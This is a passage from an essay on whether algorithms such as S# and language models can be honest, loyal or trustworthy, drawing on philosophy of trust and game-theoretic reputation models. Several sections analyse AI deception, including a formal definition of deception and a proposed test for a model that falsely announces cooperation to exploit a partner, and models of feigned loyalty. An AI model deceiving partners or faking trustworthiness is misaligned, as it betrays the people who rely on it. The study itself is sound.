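Choi also argues that someone who tends to do more than their duty is more trustworthy than someone who does only their duty. Kelp and Simion disagree. If two nurseries have identical records but one gives the children stickers on Fridays, parents may prefer it, but it isn't more trustworthy. A nursery that serves more fruit may be more trustworthy, but only because nurseries already have a duty to feed children well. This reply is less convincing for loyalty, since people often call a friend loyal for doing more than duty requires.

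J. Adam Carter and Rune Nyrup raise the harder case of YouTube's recommendation system, whose function is to keep people watching. If it does this perfectly by promoting conspiracy theories, it seems perfectly trustworthy. Kelp and Simion accept that it is trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a gang member who promptly carries out a killing is a trustworthy gang member. They add that moral rules apply to how people use the system and whether they should change it, not to how trustworthy it is.

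Nyrup would instead derive an AI's obligations from the rules that *should* govern the social practice it takes part in. Kelp and Simion consider a version in which these rules include moral ones. They object that factory machines would then have moral duties because they replaced workers.

Their answer about YouTube is consistent, but it makes the account less useful to a partner. The function of Bully, a program in the 2018 tournament, is to insist on the deal that suits it best, so on this account it is trustworthy at doing that. Its partner needs to know whether an algorithm's function includes keeping its word to them, and the strength of its disposition to fulfil that function does not show this. Other philosophers deny that a tool can have obligations at all.

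### Whether people say that a robot lied

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested how people use one of these words. He recruited 399 people online and analysed the answers of 333. Each read a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed. When a guest asks for her, Ken says she is not in the hotel. Half of the versions described Ken as an experienced employee and half as an advanced robot. Ken's statement was either false or, because the manager had just slipped out, accidentally true.

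When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken had lied, whether Ken was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants also blamed the robot about as much as the human. The clearest difference was in whether they thought Ken had intended to deceive the guest. When the statement was accidentally true, about 97% thought the human had, compared with 78% for the robot, according to Kneer's statistical model.

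The results partly support the view that behaviour is enough, since most participants were willing to say that a robot lied. But they had read in the story that the robot "thinks" the manager is in her office, so they did not have to decide from its behaviour whether it had beliefs.

The accidentally true version also counts against treating honesty as mere reliability. The guest received correct information, but most people still said the robot had lied. They were judging whether it said what it believed, which is close to sincerity, while the 2018 study measured whether players did what they said they would do.

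The finding about blame may depend on how Kneer asked the question, because participants could rate only how much blame Ken deserved. AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024) describes a study in which almost 500 people judged three cases of robot deception and explained their answers. When they found the deception unacceptable, they usually blamed others, such as the developers.

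### A program that always cooperates

Unconditional cooperation is a problem for the view that behaviour is enough. A program that always cooperates gets a perfect score on the 2018 measure of loyalty when paired with a copy of itself, yet few people would call it loyal.

A supporter of the view can reply that the measure is too narrow. Loyalty is a disposition, so it has to show in behaviour with different partners and under different temptations. Danaher similarly requires behaviour to be complete and consistent. The table shows what each of three programs would do next in the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report. The payoff maximiser assumes that its partner plays grim, and it chooses the move with the higher expected total payoff.

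| Program | Partner has always cooperated, δ = 0.75 | Partner has always cooperated, δ = 0.25 | Partner has always defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Tit for tat | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| Payoff maximiser | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

The 2018 measure resembles the first test, which all three programs pass. Lowering δ to 0.25 adds a temptation to defect, because cooperating with a grim partner now earns an expected 4 points and defecting earns about 5.3. The payoff maximiser therefore defects and fails, but the program that always cooperates would pass however strong the temptation. That program can be identified because it treats a partner who has always defected exactly like one who has always cooperated.

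So the reply works only if loyalty also has to be selective. A selectively loyal person can stay loyal to a friend who exploits them, as long as they would not do the same for every stranger. A fair test therefore needs at least two partners with different histories. Tit for tat passes the tests in the table, but it responds only to the last round, so it treats a partner who has cooperated once the same as one who has cooperated a thousand times. Another test could check whether an algorithm forgives a single lapse more readily after a long period of cooperation.

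An advantage of this view is that when someone says a program lacks something essential to loyalty, the view's supporters can ask what the program would do differently if it had that quality, and then test for that behaviour. The drawback is that a high score on the 2018 measure no longer establishes loyalty. Tests with varied partners would also reveal more about S#, which retaliates when a partner exploits it but may exploit a partner who never retaliates.

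### Borrowing words from psychology

Even with a better measure, there is a question about whether researchers should use these words at all. Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, see little harm in terms such as "memory", which has a separate technical meaning in computing, or "learning", which is very broad. They are more concerned about words such as "agency" and "theory of mind", the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others. They give three reasons for caution:

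- Psychologists have spent decades working out what counts as evidence for these abilities in animals, and AI researchers may apply the words by looser standards. One neural network passed a standard test of theory of mind, but psychologists would say that it had only learned to predict behaviour.
- Many of these words carry moral or legal implications, and policymakers and journalists often can't tell when a researcher means them in a technical sense.
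- Familiar words may stop researchers from noticing that a machine does something new, for which a new concept would be better.

"Honest" and "loyal" are not among their examples, but the second reason applies to them especially well, because both words are usually praise.

Official bodies face a similar problem with the phrase "trustworthy AI", which appears in the European Union's ethics guidelines. One defence of such language is that the public already thinks about machines this way, but the evidence for this is mixed. Although people often explain a robot's actions in the same terms as a person's, they return fewer favours to an AI than to a human stranger.

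People may also repeat things about AI without connecting them to their other beliefs. Someone might say that a driverless car made a mistake, agree that only something with intentions can make a mistake, and deny that the car has any. The anthropologist Dan Sperber calls such half-understood beliefs semi-propositional, and has used the idea to explain religious beliefs. If experts call machines trustworthy, they may encourage the public to accept the description without working out what it implies.

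Researchers can answer that a stated definition removes the danger. If they explain in the paper how they measured loyalty, readers know what the word means there and can disagree with its use. This is a good answer for people who read the paper.

Defining the words by behaviour did not work for people who read the news. Inverse quoted Crandall on what he meant by "disloyal" and "dishonest", then described the machines as "programmed to value honesty". New Atlas' *Morality algorithm lets machines cooperate and compromise better than humans* used both words without defining either. One reader commented that the headline would be accurate only if people redefined morality as a way of calculating compromises.

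Coverage of language models has had the same problem. *AI deception?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, criticises a 2024 news story for stating that AI models were getting better at lying "on purpose". The post makes the same criticism of the research papers behind the story, which attributed intentions to chatbots without seriously discussing whether they have any.

Journalists and BYU both dropped the definition of honesty in 2018. The university's own article quoted Crandall as saying that "about half of the humans lied at some point". The study did not show that they lied, because it did not measure whether people were sincere when they made a proposal. Some who broke one may have meant it at the time and then reacted to something their partner did.

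## The view that honesty and loyalty need a mind or a commitment

Many philosophers would say that keeping its proposals does not make S# honest because it never meant them, whereas people may mean even the proposals they break. Some of these philosophers think honesty needs a mind with beliefs and intentions. Others think it needs a commitment to someone, so that a player who breaks their word wrongs the partner as well as lowering the partner's score. Both groups can make a similar case about loyalty.

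### Relying on something and trusting someone

Relying on something means acting on the assumption that it will behave in a certain way. Climbers rely on their ropes, and a player who cooperates because S# has announced cooperation relies on S#. Philosophers widely agree that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what that is.

Baier argues in *Trust and Antitrust* that people who trust someone depend on that person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in, they might have felt disappointed, but he would not have let them down or betrayed them. Customers can likewise rely on a shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoned food off the shelves, but they trust him only if they also count on him not to want them harmed.

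By this standard, people in repeated games often rely on each other without trust. If a player cooperates only because she fears retaliation, her partner is relying on her fear, not her goodwill. Baier's distinction therefore separates players by motive, and it puts some humans in the same group as S#.

Richard Holton describes trust as involving what P. F. Strawson called the participant attitude, in which we treat someone as a person and respond to them with feelings such as resentment and gratitude. Someone who trusts a friend is ready to feel betrayed if the friend fails them. A driver may feel frustrated when the car breaks down, but it would make no sense to feel betrayed by it.

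Katherine Hawley holds that trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes her example of a glass vase. If a person entrusted with the vase carelessly breaks it, the owner may demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, the owner may be upset but can't reasonably demand an apology from the shelf.

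Hawley also defines distrust as believing that someone has a commitment but not relying on them to meet it. Nobody relies on a table to tell the time, but it would be strange to say that people distrust it, as the University of St Andrews notes in discussing her work. If S# has no commitments, its partners can't distrust it either, only decline to rely on it.

Someone who keeps a promise grudgingly has met a commitment, which is enough for Hawley, but has shown little of the goodwill that Baier requires. An algorithm without feelings would clearly fail Baier's test, but applying Hawley's would first require settling whether an algorithm can take on a commitment.

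### Why Ryan thinks AI can't be trusted

Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. The argument starts from five conditions that might hold when one person, A, trusts another, B, to do something:

1. A is confident that B will do it.
2. A believes that B is competent to do it.
3. A is vulnerable to what B does.
4. A may feel betrayed if B does not do it.
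5. A thinks that B has the right kind of motive.

Ryan accepts that AI can satisfy the first three. A player who has watched S# cooperate for twenty rounds may be confident that it will continue, and S# is plainly able to. The player is also vulnerable, since they earn nothing for a round if they cooperate and S# defects.

Ryan thinks the fourth condition fails because AI can disappoint people but not betray them. Ryan borrows an example from Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him to treat them well, but if they know why he does so, he can't betray them. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a robot chauffeur that won't drive through a red light when his wife urgently needs to reach a hospital. Tavani would feel let down, but he admits that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because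 its software didn't allow it to do anything else.

Whether the fifth condition fails depends on the theory of trust:

- On **affective** accounts such as Baier's, B must act out of goodwill towards A. Ryan argues that AI feels nothing about the people who count on it, so it can't be moved by their trust.
- On **normative** accounts, B must have a commitment to the relationship and must be responsible for breaking it. Ryan argues that responsibility belongs to the people and companies that build and use AI.
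- On **rational** accounts, B's motive does not matter. A simply predicts what B will do, and AI can meet this standard.

Ryan argues that rational accounts of trust describe only reliance, which is a prediction based on past performance, and not trust. People sometimes trust beyond what the record supports, for example when they sign a peace treaty with a government that has broken earlier agreements.

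The argument about goodwill is convincing for S#, which has an aspiration level and a set of experts but nothing that could plausibly be concern for its partner. The argument about responsibility is weaker. Ryan worries that companies would escape blame if people held AI responsible, but two parties can be responsible for the same harm. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, but the employee is still at fault. So the need to hold companies accountable does not show that AI could never be responsible too.

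Ryan also draws on Karen Jones, whose own account leaves more room for machines. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her 1996 statement that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted". Jones thought only things with wills could have goodwill, but she interpreted "will" broadly enough to include firms and government bodies. On her account, people would have to ask whether each program is an agent or merely machinery.

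### Honesty as following the rules others can count on

The philosophers Nathan Howard and N. G. Laskowski base honesty on trust. According to the University of Maryland's *Nick in Political Philosophy* (2026), they start from cheating instead of lying and argue that being honest requires upholding the rules of an activity. They can therefore explain why someone who steals from a shop or moves a chess piece while the opponent isn't looking is dishonest, even if they say nothing.

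Under the definitions quoted in *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026), an act is honest towards someone if it upholds the trust that person has a right to under the unspoken agreement governing such acts, and does so by following the agreement's norms. It is dishonest if it violates that trust by culpably breaking those norms.

Stairs (2024), in *Honesty and Trust*, illustrates this with two examples. Bob tells Alice that Carl will be out of town, although he doesn't believe it. People could not rely on one another's statements unless speakers normally believed them, so Bob has violated a trust that Alice was entitled to have. Fran tells an acquaintance that she is fine, although she has a terrible migraine. The customs of polite conversation set aside the usual rule that speakers should believe what they say, so she has not violated any legitimate trust.

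One act can belong to two activities with different rules. A poker player who bluffs does what the game allows, and the other players have no right to expect anything else. The same bluff would be dishonest if judged as an ordinary assertion. Howard and Laskowski also describe an accountant who promises her boss to lie to the auditors, and does so. She keeps faith with her boss but violates the auditors' trust.

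This raises a problem for the way the 2018 study counted honesty. Its participants could send any message on the list, and messages were cheap talk. Someone who proposed cooperation and then defected was dishonest if the ordinary rules about proposals still applied, but might have been playing honestly if proposing a plan was simply a move in the game, like a bluff in poker. A count of broken proposals does not show which rules the players thought they were following, so it is not enough to tell which description is right.

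### Honesty as giving reasons for trust

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues agree that honesty is tied to trust, but think Howard and Laskowski tie it too closely to what people already have a right to expect. In one example, Connor notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his new partner's profits, although they had agreed on 16%. Checking the contract for her is not his job, but he tells her anyway. He is being especially honest, and he gives her a reason to trust him more than she was entitled to before.

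Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also think dishonesty can be blameless. Someone who lies to a murderer about where the intended victim is hiding acts dishonestly but does the right thing, whereas Howard and Laskowski's definition counts only culpable breaches as dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues therefore remove both entitlement and blame from the definition. On their account, an act is honest to the extent that it gives the other person objective reasons to trust the agent as a cooperative partner in whatever they are doing together, and dishonest if it gives objective reasons for distrust.

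"Objective" means that the reasons depend on the facts and not on what the other person thinks. They are the facts a fully informed and well-meaning bystander would mention when advising that person whether to trust the agent. If someone carefully reports a surprising truth and the listener wrongly takes it for a lie, the report was still honest. A true statement can also be dishonest. Saint Athanasius met his persecutors rowing the other way on a river, and they asked him where Athanasius was. He answered "Not far away" and rowed past them. He said nothing false, but he deliberately told them less than they needed to know.

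Honesty in speech can also require caution. Norma has read the weather report and believes it won't rain. Bob asks her whether it will rain because he is planning a hike that would be dangerous in wet weather. Norma knows she is occasionally wrong and that Bob would not stake his safety on her evidence, so telling him flatly that it won't rain would be less than fully honest. The same answer would be fine if he only wanted to know whether to take an umbrella.

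To meet this standard, S# would have to do more than keep its proposals. It sometimes switches experts after announcing a plan, and it cannot use any of its 19 sentences to warn the partner that this might happen. Its greed need not be dishonest, because an expert that openly demands the larger share of the points and then plays accordingly hides nothing about the deal it wants.

### Cooperating in order to exploit

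A record of cooperation can be part of a deception. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues describe Melanie, who plans to steal all of her victim's money and gains the victim's trust by helping out where she can and being cooperative in conversation. Similarly, Stairs mentions that criminals could use a chatbot that says only true things to win someone's trust before committing a cybercrime.

Each of Melanie's acts looks honest on its own. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues explain why she is still dishonest using the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's idea that one action can have several true descriptions. A man moving a pump handle may also be pumping water and poisoning a household, and if he knows about the poison, he may be doing all three intentionally. Melanie is helping her victim, but she is also deceiving them, because the help serves a dishonest end. Her acts give the victim some reason to trust her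 when described as help, but reason to distrust her when described as deception.

Suppose the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report lasts ten rounds and the partner always cooperates. A player who cooperates nine times and then defects earns 32 points, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout. One such player might have planned the final defection from the beginning and cooperated until then so that the partner would not suspect it. Another might have meant to cooperate to the end but given in to temptation in round ten. Their moves and scores are identical, but only the first was deceiving the partner during the first nine rounds.

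Someone who thinks behaviour is enough can reply that the two players have different dispositions. If the partner had become suspicious in round five, Melanie, the planner, might have worked harder to regain their trust, while the other player might not have bothered. But observers would need to know what plan they were testing for, and Melanie would try to pass their tests. Evidence about her plan would settle the matter more directly than further rounds of cooperation.

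A hidden plan does not by itself make someone dishonest. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues consider someone who intends to run away from a murderer but answers the murderer's questions truthfully because they are a hopeless liar. This person's answers are honest because the escape does not depend on the murderer believing them. Similarly, a player who intends to stop cooperating later in a game is like Melanie only if the earlier cooperation is a means of exploiting the partner.

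### Honesty without a person

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues think a system can be called honest or dishonest only if it is fitting to treat it as a person. Following Holton's account of trust, they argue that acting honestly means giving someone reasons for trust, and that trusting someone is one way of treating them as a person. They do not say whether any AI system could be a person.

This creates a dilemma for some plans to make powerful AI safe. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that makes predictions without acting as an agent, and they argue that its honesty would help make it safe. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues hold that every person must be an agent. On their view, a system without agency is not a person and can be neither honest nor dishonest, while a system that can be honest has the agency that the plan was meant to prevent.

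Bengio and colleagues could avoid the dilemma by using a less demanding notion of honesty. Their system is supposed to report the probabilities that follow from its data and a fixed set of starting assumptions. They could call it honest if its reports match those probabilities, much as people call a calculator reliable if it displays the right answer. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues recommend using the word "reliability" instead. The dilemma therefore doesn't undermine the technical plan, but it does rule out defending the plan by pointing to what honest people are like.

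The link between trust and persons is disputed. Laskowski, who shares the view that honesty is a matter of trust, thinks developers should make chatbots honest. According to MINT's *Book Chapter*, his chapter bases the honesty of AI on vindicating human expectations. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues also concede that their definition would cover tools if Simion and Kelp were right that a tool's function gives it obligations, though they doubt this. People can therefore accept everything Nejati-Mehr and colleagues say about Athanasius and Melanie and still disagree about whether S# is the kind of thing that can be honest.

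### Definitions that need beliefs or intentions

Other definitions require a mind only in a limited sense. Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, notes that a statement can be honest without being true, and vice versa, which may be why people often think that honesty concerns the facts as the speaker sees them. Owain Evans and colleagues adopted a definition of this kind in 2021, calling an AI honest if it believes whatever it states and truthful if whatever it states is true.

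Evans and colleagues preferred truthfulness to honesty as a standard for AI because they worried that a system trained only to be honest would come to believe whatever it was useful to say, and would carelessly state falsehoods it should have recognised. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues reply that these problems come from a definition of honesty that requires too little. They imagine a detective who takes a pill that makes him believe the earth is flat, so that he can pass a lie detector and infiltrate a flat-earth society. At the meeting he says only what he believes, but he took the pill as part of a plan to deceive, which a fully honest agent would never have done.

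Francis Rhys Ward, one of the three authors of *Honesty and Its Limits*, had earlier worked with other colleagues on a formal definition of deception, published in 2023. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it. Beliefs and intentions here are patterns in how agents decide:

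- An agent **believes** a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would act differently after observing that it was false.
- An agent **intentionally causes** an outcome if getting that outcome was its reason for acting. To check this, one asks whether some other course of action would have been just as good for the agent if the outcome had been guaranteed anyway.

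Suppose a program announces "I will cooperate" while planning to defect. The partner believes it and cooperates, and the program earns 5 points. The announcement was useful only because it led the partner to cooperate, since the program could have earned the same 5 points by staying silent if the partner had been certain to cooperate anyway. The program therefore intentionally caused the partner's decision. The partner also had a false belief, provided they would have defected if they had seen the program's next move.

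Oddly, the last condition implies that a partner who cooperates unconditionally can't be deceived about the program's next move, because nothing they could learn about it would change what they do. By this definition, the program can exploit such a partner without deceiving them.

The four accounts ask for different things from S# and from a language model:

| Account | What it asks for | S# | A language model |
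|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues | Belief in whatever one states | Has a plan behind each proposal, but arguably no belief about it | Needs beliefs that are separate from its statements |
| Ward and colleagues (2023) | For deception, a false belief caused on purpose | Does not choose messages for their effect on beliefs | Could deceive, and researchers could test for it |
| Howard and Laskowski | Following norms that others have a right to count on | Must follow norms and not merely match them | The same, with norms that depend on its role |
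| Nejati-Mehr and colleagues | Reasons for trust from something fit to be treated as a person | Very unlikely to qualify | Unsettled |

S# does well on the definition of deception because each expert's messages come from its own plan. It cannot work out that a false announcement would change its partner's beliefs. But Nejati-Mehr and colleagues point out that avoiding insincerity is not enough to make something honest. S# may be more like a thermometer, which cannot lie, than a person who could lie but doesn't.

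A language model writes its own messages, so researchers could look for deception by changing the game. They could tell the model that its partner's move is already fixed and see whether it still says it will cooperate and then defects. If it makes the false announcement only when the partner can still respond, that is evidence that it does so to influence the partner, although it might also react to the changed instructions for unrelated reasons. Researchers can run this test without deciding whether the model is conscious or a person.

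The norms that apply to a language model are less clear than those for a chess player. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues argue that what honesty requires depends on a speaker's social role. A lawyer in court may withhold facts that would harm a client, but a friend who withheld the same facts when asked might be dishonest. Anthropic describes its model Claude as something like a brilliant friend with expert knowledge, and people also use chatbots as therapists and research assistants. An experimenter may prompt the model to maximise its own points without specifying whether its partner should expect a friend's candour or a poker player's bluffing.

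### What loyalty asks for beyond steadiness

Philosophers usually explain loyalty in terms of attachment. John Kleinig describes it as a disposition to persist in an attachment that a person values for its own sake, with a commitment to the other party's interests that may require sacrifice. The attachment need not be a good one, so a gangster can be loyal to his gang. In 1908, Josiah Royce described loyalty as willing and thorough devotion to a cause.

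Kleinig's description covers whether a player values the relationship itself, cares how the partner fares, and would accept some loss for the partner's sake. The 2018 measure leaves these out, so a player who keeps cooperating only for the points can get a perfect score. S# calculates its partner's payoffs, but it uses them to design deals and punishments and has no goal of making its partner better off.

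A loyal person is also attached to someone in particular. Andrew Oldenquist pointed out that a patriot who values her country only for its good qualities should equally value any other country with the same qualities. If she is loyal, she cares that this country is hers. During a game, S# responds to the moves and messages it receives. If someone secretly replaced its partner with another who behaved identically, this would not be a loss under its rules.

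The people in the experiment could not have noticed such a replacement either, because the computer hid their partners' identities. Anonymous games are therefore a poor test of attachment in people as well as in algorithms. A person may still become attached to "whoever is on the other side", and would probably object on learning that the experimenter had swapped partners halfway through, whereas S# has no way to form such an objection.

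On one less demanding account, S# looks more loyal. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that loyalty keeps people from leaving an organisation as soon as it disappoints them, giving them time to complain and try to improve it. The trigger strategies in S# do something similar when they send a complaint about a broken deal and later propose the deal again. But Hirschman was interested in what loyalty does for an organisation, and members may stay out of affection or habit. S# reproduces some of the effects of loyalty without the attachment that Kleinig describes.

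### Degrees, unsettled cases and the need for a word

One reply is that trust, honesty and loyalty come in degrees. Donati suggests that trust lies on a spectrum, with sophisticated AI somewhere between people and inanimate objects. A self-driving car may have to choose whether to endanger pedestrians or its passengers, and that choice matters morally in a way that the collapse of a bookshelf does not.

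But high stakes don't make something trustworthy. A landmine can kill people, but nobody thinks it betrays them. Donati anticipates this example and answers that an autonomous weapon assesses a situation and decides whether to attack, whereas a landmine just goes off. This is a better reason because it concerns what the system can do, not how much damage results. It would place S# above a landmine, because S# adjusts to its partner, but well below a person who understands what a broken promise means to someone else.

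The definition in *Honesty and Its Limits* also allows acts to be more or less honest, but only when it is fitting to treat the actor as a person. Anyone who argues that algorithms can be honest to some degree has to show that this condition can be partly met. Jones's remark about firms offers some help, because people hold companies to their commitments without supposing that a company has feelings. At least some of the practice of trust therefore seems possible without a human mind. But companies consist of people who can understand the commitments and answer for them.

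Another reply is that nobody has settled which systems are persons. In 2020, Ryan discussed only narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks, and regarded general AI as speculative. S# is clearly narrow AI. The term fits much less well for a language model that can play the prisoner's dilemma, explain why betrayal hurts and help with a tax return. Ryan's conclusion therefore doesn't automatically apply to such a model, though this doesn't show that the model is a person.

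The most practical reply is that partners need some word for the difference between an algorithm that keeps its announcements and one that doesn't. Ryan suggests "reliable," but that word is too broad by itself. A program that defects whenever it announces cooperation and cooperates whenever it announces defection is perfectly reliable, since a partner who knows its habit can predict every move, but people would still want to distinguish it from S#.

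People who hold this view can still describe what the algorithm does reliably. A partner learns at least as much about S#'s next move from "S# usually does what it announces" as from "S# is honest", and the first description does not suggest that S# means what it says or owes the partner anything. The longer description is less convenient, but it makes it easier to notice what it leaves out, such as whether S# will exploit a partner who never retaliates.

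## The view that incentives explain the behaviour

"S# usually does what it announces" predicts S#'s behaviour but doesn't explain it. Some people think the payoffs are the whole explanation. A player keeps cooperating because it would lose points later if it defected, and it keeps its announcements because a partner who catches it in a lie will stop believing it. On this view, "loyal" and "honest" are names for strategies that earn a player more points. Anyone who knows the payoffs, the chance of another round and the partner's strategy can work out what a self-interested player will do, and calling that player loyal adds nothing to the prediction. It may even make the prediction worse, because the word suggests that the player will carry on as before even when the payoffs give it a reason to stop.

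### When loyalty pays

With a grim partner, who never forgives a defection, and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δ is 1/2 or more. To see what this threshold depends on, let T be the payoff for exploiting a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. Defecting gains T − R once, then costs R − P in every later round. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation is stable when

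(R − P) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The comparison is the same after every round because the expected number of remaining rounds never changes. If δ is 0.75, a player who cares only about its own points has no more reason to defect in round 200 than in round 2. Two such players playing grim would get a perfect score on the 2018 measure of loyalty.

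A small change in the payoffs can end this kind of loyalty without any change in the player. Suppose δ is 0.6 and mutual defection now gives each player 2 points instead of 1. The threshold rises to 2/3, which is above δ, so the player does better by defecting at once, which earns an expected 8 points compared with 7.5 for cooperating.

Grim's threat is not very believable, since both players would earn more after a defection by cooperating again. A shorter punishment is easier to believe but deters less. If the partner defects for two rounds and then forgives, a defection gains 2 points and loses 2δ + 2δ², so δ must be at least about 0.62 for the punishment to deter it. S# punishes in roughly this way, so a person who cooperates steadily with S# may also be doing so only because it earns more points.

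The same reasoning applies to honesty. Suppose a partner believes a player's announcements of cooperation until the player breaks one, and from then on ignores them and defects. The player then gains and loses as much by breaking an announcement as by defecting on a grim partner. Once δ reaches 1/2, a self-interested player will keep every announcement, even though announcements don't directly affect payoffs and aren't binding.

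### Copying a loyal player

Incentives can explain why people often cooperate until shortly before the end of a game with a known last round. Two selfish players who are certain about each other should defect throughout. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps et al., 1982) showed that slight uncertainty in one player about the other can give selfish players good reason to cooperate until near the end.

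Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and the partner thinks there is a 10% chance that the player is committed, meaning that they can only play tit for tat. If the partner defects throughout, they earn at most 5 points in one round and 1 point in each of the other 99, a total of 104. They could instead cooperate until the player defects, and defect from then on. This earns 300 points against a committed player and at least 99 against a selfish one, because the worst that can happen is a defection in the first round. The expected total is at least

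0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 99 = 119.1.

The partner therefore does better by giving the player a chance. Even a 3% chance of a committed player would be enough.

A selfish player can take advantage of this. If they defect first, they reveal that they are selfish, since a committed player would never do that. Both players then defect until the end, so defecting in the first round earns the selfish player at most 104 points. They can earn almost three times as much by copying tit for tat.

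Kreps and colleagues proved that the selfish player is certain to copy tit for tat while the number of rounds left is above a limit. This limit depends on the payoffs and on how likely the partner thinks a committed player is, but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, and a partner who puts that chance at 10%, the limit is 62 rounds. The selfish player therefore copies tit for tat for at least the first 38 rounds of a 100-round game and the first 938 of a 1,000-round game.

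The copying may last much longer than this because the limit is cautious. For one set of payoffs, it allows for defections in the last ten rounds even if the partner is certain that the player is committed, although in that case a defection should occur only in the last round.

As long as an uncommitted player is certain to copy a committed one, the partner can't learn from the player's cooperation which type they face. The partner started out believing there was a 10% chance that the player was committed, and after 38 rounds of perfect cooperation still believes it is 10%.

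Cooperation can continue even when the partner isn't fooled. Kreps and colleagues describe a case in which the partner knows that the player is selfish, but the player isn't sure that the partner knows. The player keeps pretending to be loyal, and the partner pretends to believe it because doing so earns the partner more. So steady cooperation doesn't show that either player believes the other is loyal.

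Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this model in an experiment and concluded that it seemed to predict behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation can also be worthwhile without doubt about the other player's character, if there is a very small amount of uncertainty about the number of rounds or about what the other player knows of it.

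### Telling the truth until a lie pays

Economists have built similar models of honesty. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) considers someone who must decide whether to trust a person whose motives are uncertain. A speaker becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and the theory describes when the speaker benefits from exploiting that reputation. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) notes that an enemy has an incentive to behave like a friend to get better opportunities later.

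The best time for an enemy to exploit a listener's trust depends on the stakes. Suppose an enemy gives advice in four rounds, with stakes of 1, 2, 10 and 3 points. If the listener believes a lie, the enemy gains the points at stake, but the listener will never believe them again. Telling the truth gains nothing in that round. The enemy does best by telling the truth in rounds 1 and 2, which gives them a perfect record, and then lying in round 3.

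A listener who understands this will grow more suspicious as the stakes rise, which makes the lie less profitable and the solutions of the full models less simple. According to *Political Correctness* (Morris 2001), the main result of Sobel's model and a later version of it is that a bad adviser sometimes tells the truth to invest in a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

In Morris's model, an adviser reports which of two equally likely states of the world holds, 0 or 1. A good adviser wants the listener to make the right decision, while a bad one always wants the listener to believe that the state is 1. In the last round, the good adviser tells the truth and the bad one always reports 1. If a good adviser's information is right 90% of the time and the listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the adviser is good, a report of 1 raises the listener's estimate of the probability of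 state 1 from 50% to 63%. The same report raises it to 83% if the listener thinks there is a 90% chance that the adviser is good. A bad adviser therefore has a selfish reason to seem good in earlier rounds.

Even a good adviser may have a reason to lie. Morris imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker may suspect her of racism and take her later advice less seriously. She may therefore recommend affirmative action, although she shares the policy maker's aims completely and cares about her reputation only because she wants to be useful in future. One could not predict this lie from her good intentions without also knowing how telling the truth would affect her reputation.

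Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, study repeated games in which the players can choose how the stakes change over time. In their model, an adviser informs a decision-maker who may have a hidden bias. The adviser stops providing information after seeing a biased decision, so a biased decision-maker behaves well as long as enough is at stake later.

In one example, the game lasts ten rounds, the stakes quadruple each round, and the adviser initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the decision-maker is unbiased. For the first six rounds, biased decision-makers act exactly like unbiased ones, so the adviser's estimate stays at 10%. After that, biased decision-makers sometimes act on their bias, so good behaviour becomes evidence that a decision-maker is unbiased. If a decision-maker has behaved well throughout, the adviser's estimate is 50% at the start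 of the last round.

### Trust as encapsulated interest

If selfish people can be this dependable, trusting them may be reasonable. The political scientist Russell Hardin held that we trust people when we think it is in their interest to take our interests seriously, usually because they want the relationship to continue. He called this encapsulated interest, because their interests then include ours. *Trust in the Lives of Young People* describes trust in Hardin's sense as a belief based on rational thought and extensive knowledge of the other person. It contrasts this with Karen Jones's view that trust depends largely on an attitude of optimism, whatever the evidence.

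A supplier who hopes to keep a customer for years has a reason to find out what that customer needs and to adapt when those needs change. This is encapsulated interest, which involves more than wanting the same thing. Two drivers approaching each other both want to avoid a crash, but neither needs to care what else the other wants.

In the prisoner's dilemma, this reason is stronger when δ is higher. If two players cooperate and δ is 0.75, each expects 12 points from now on, and 9 of them depend on the partner's cooperation in later rounds. If δ is 0.25, each expects 4 points, and only 1 comes from later rounds. Under Hardin's account, trust would be reasonable in the first game and risky in the second, even with the same partner.

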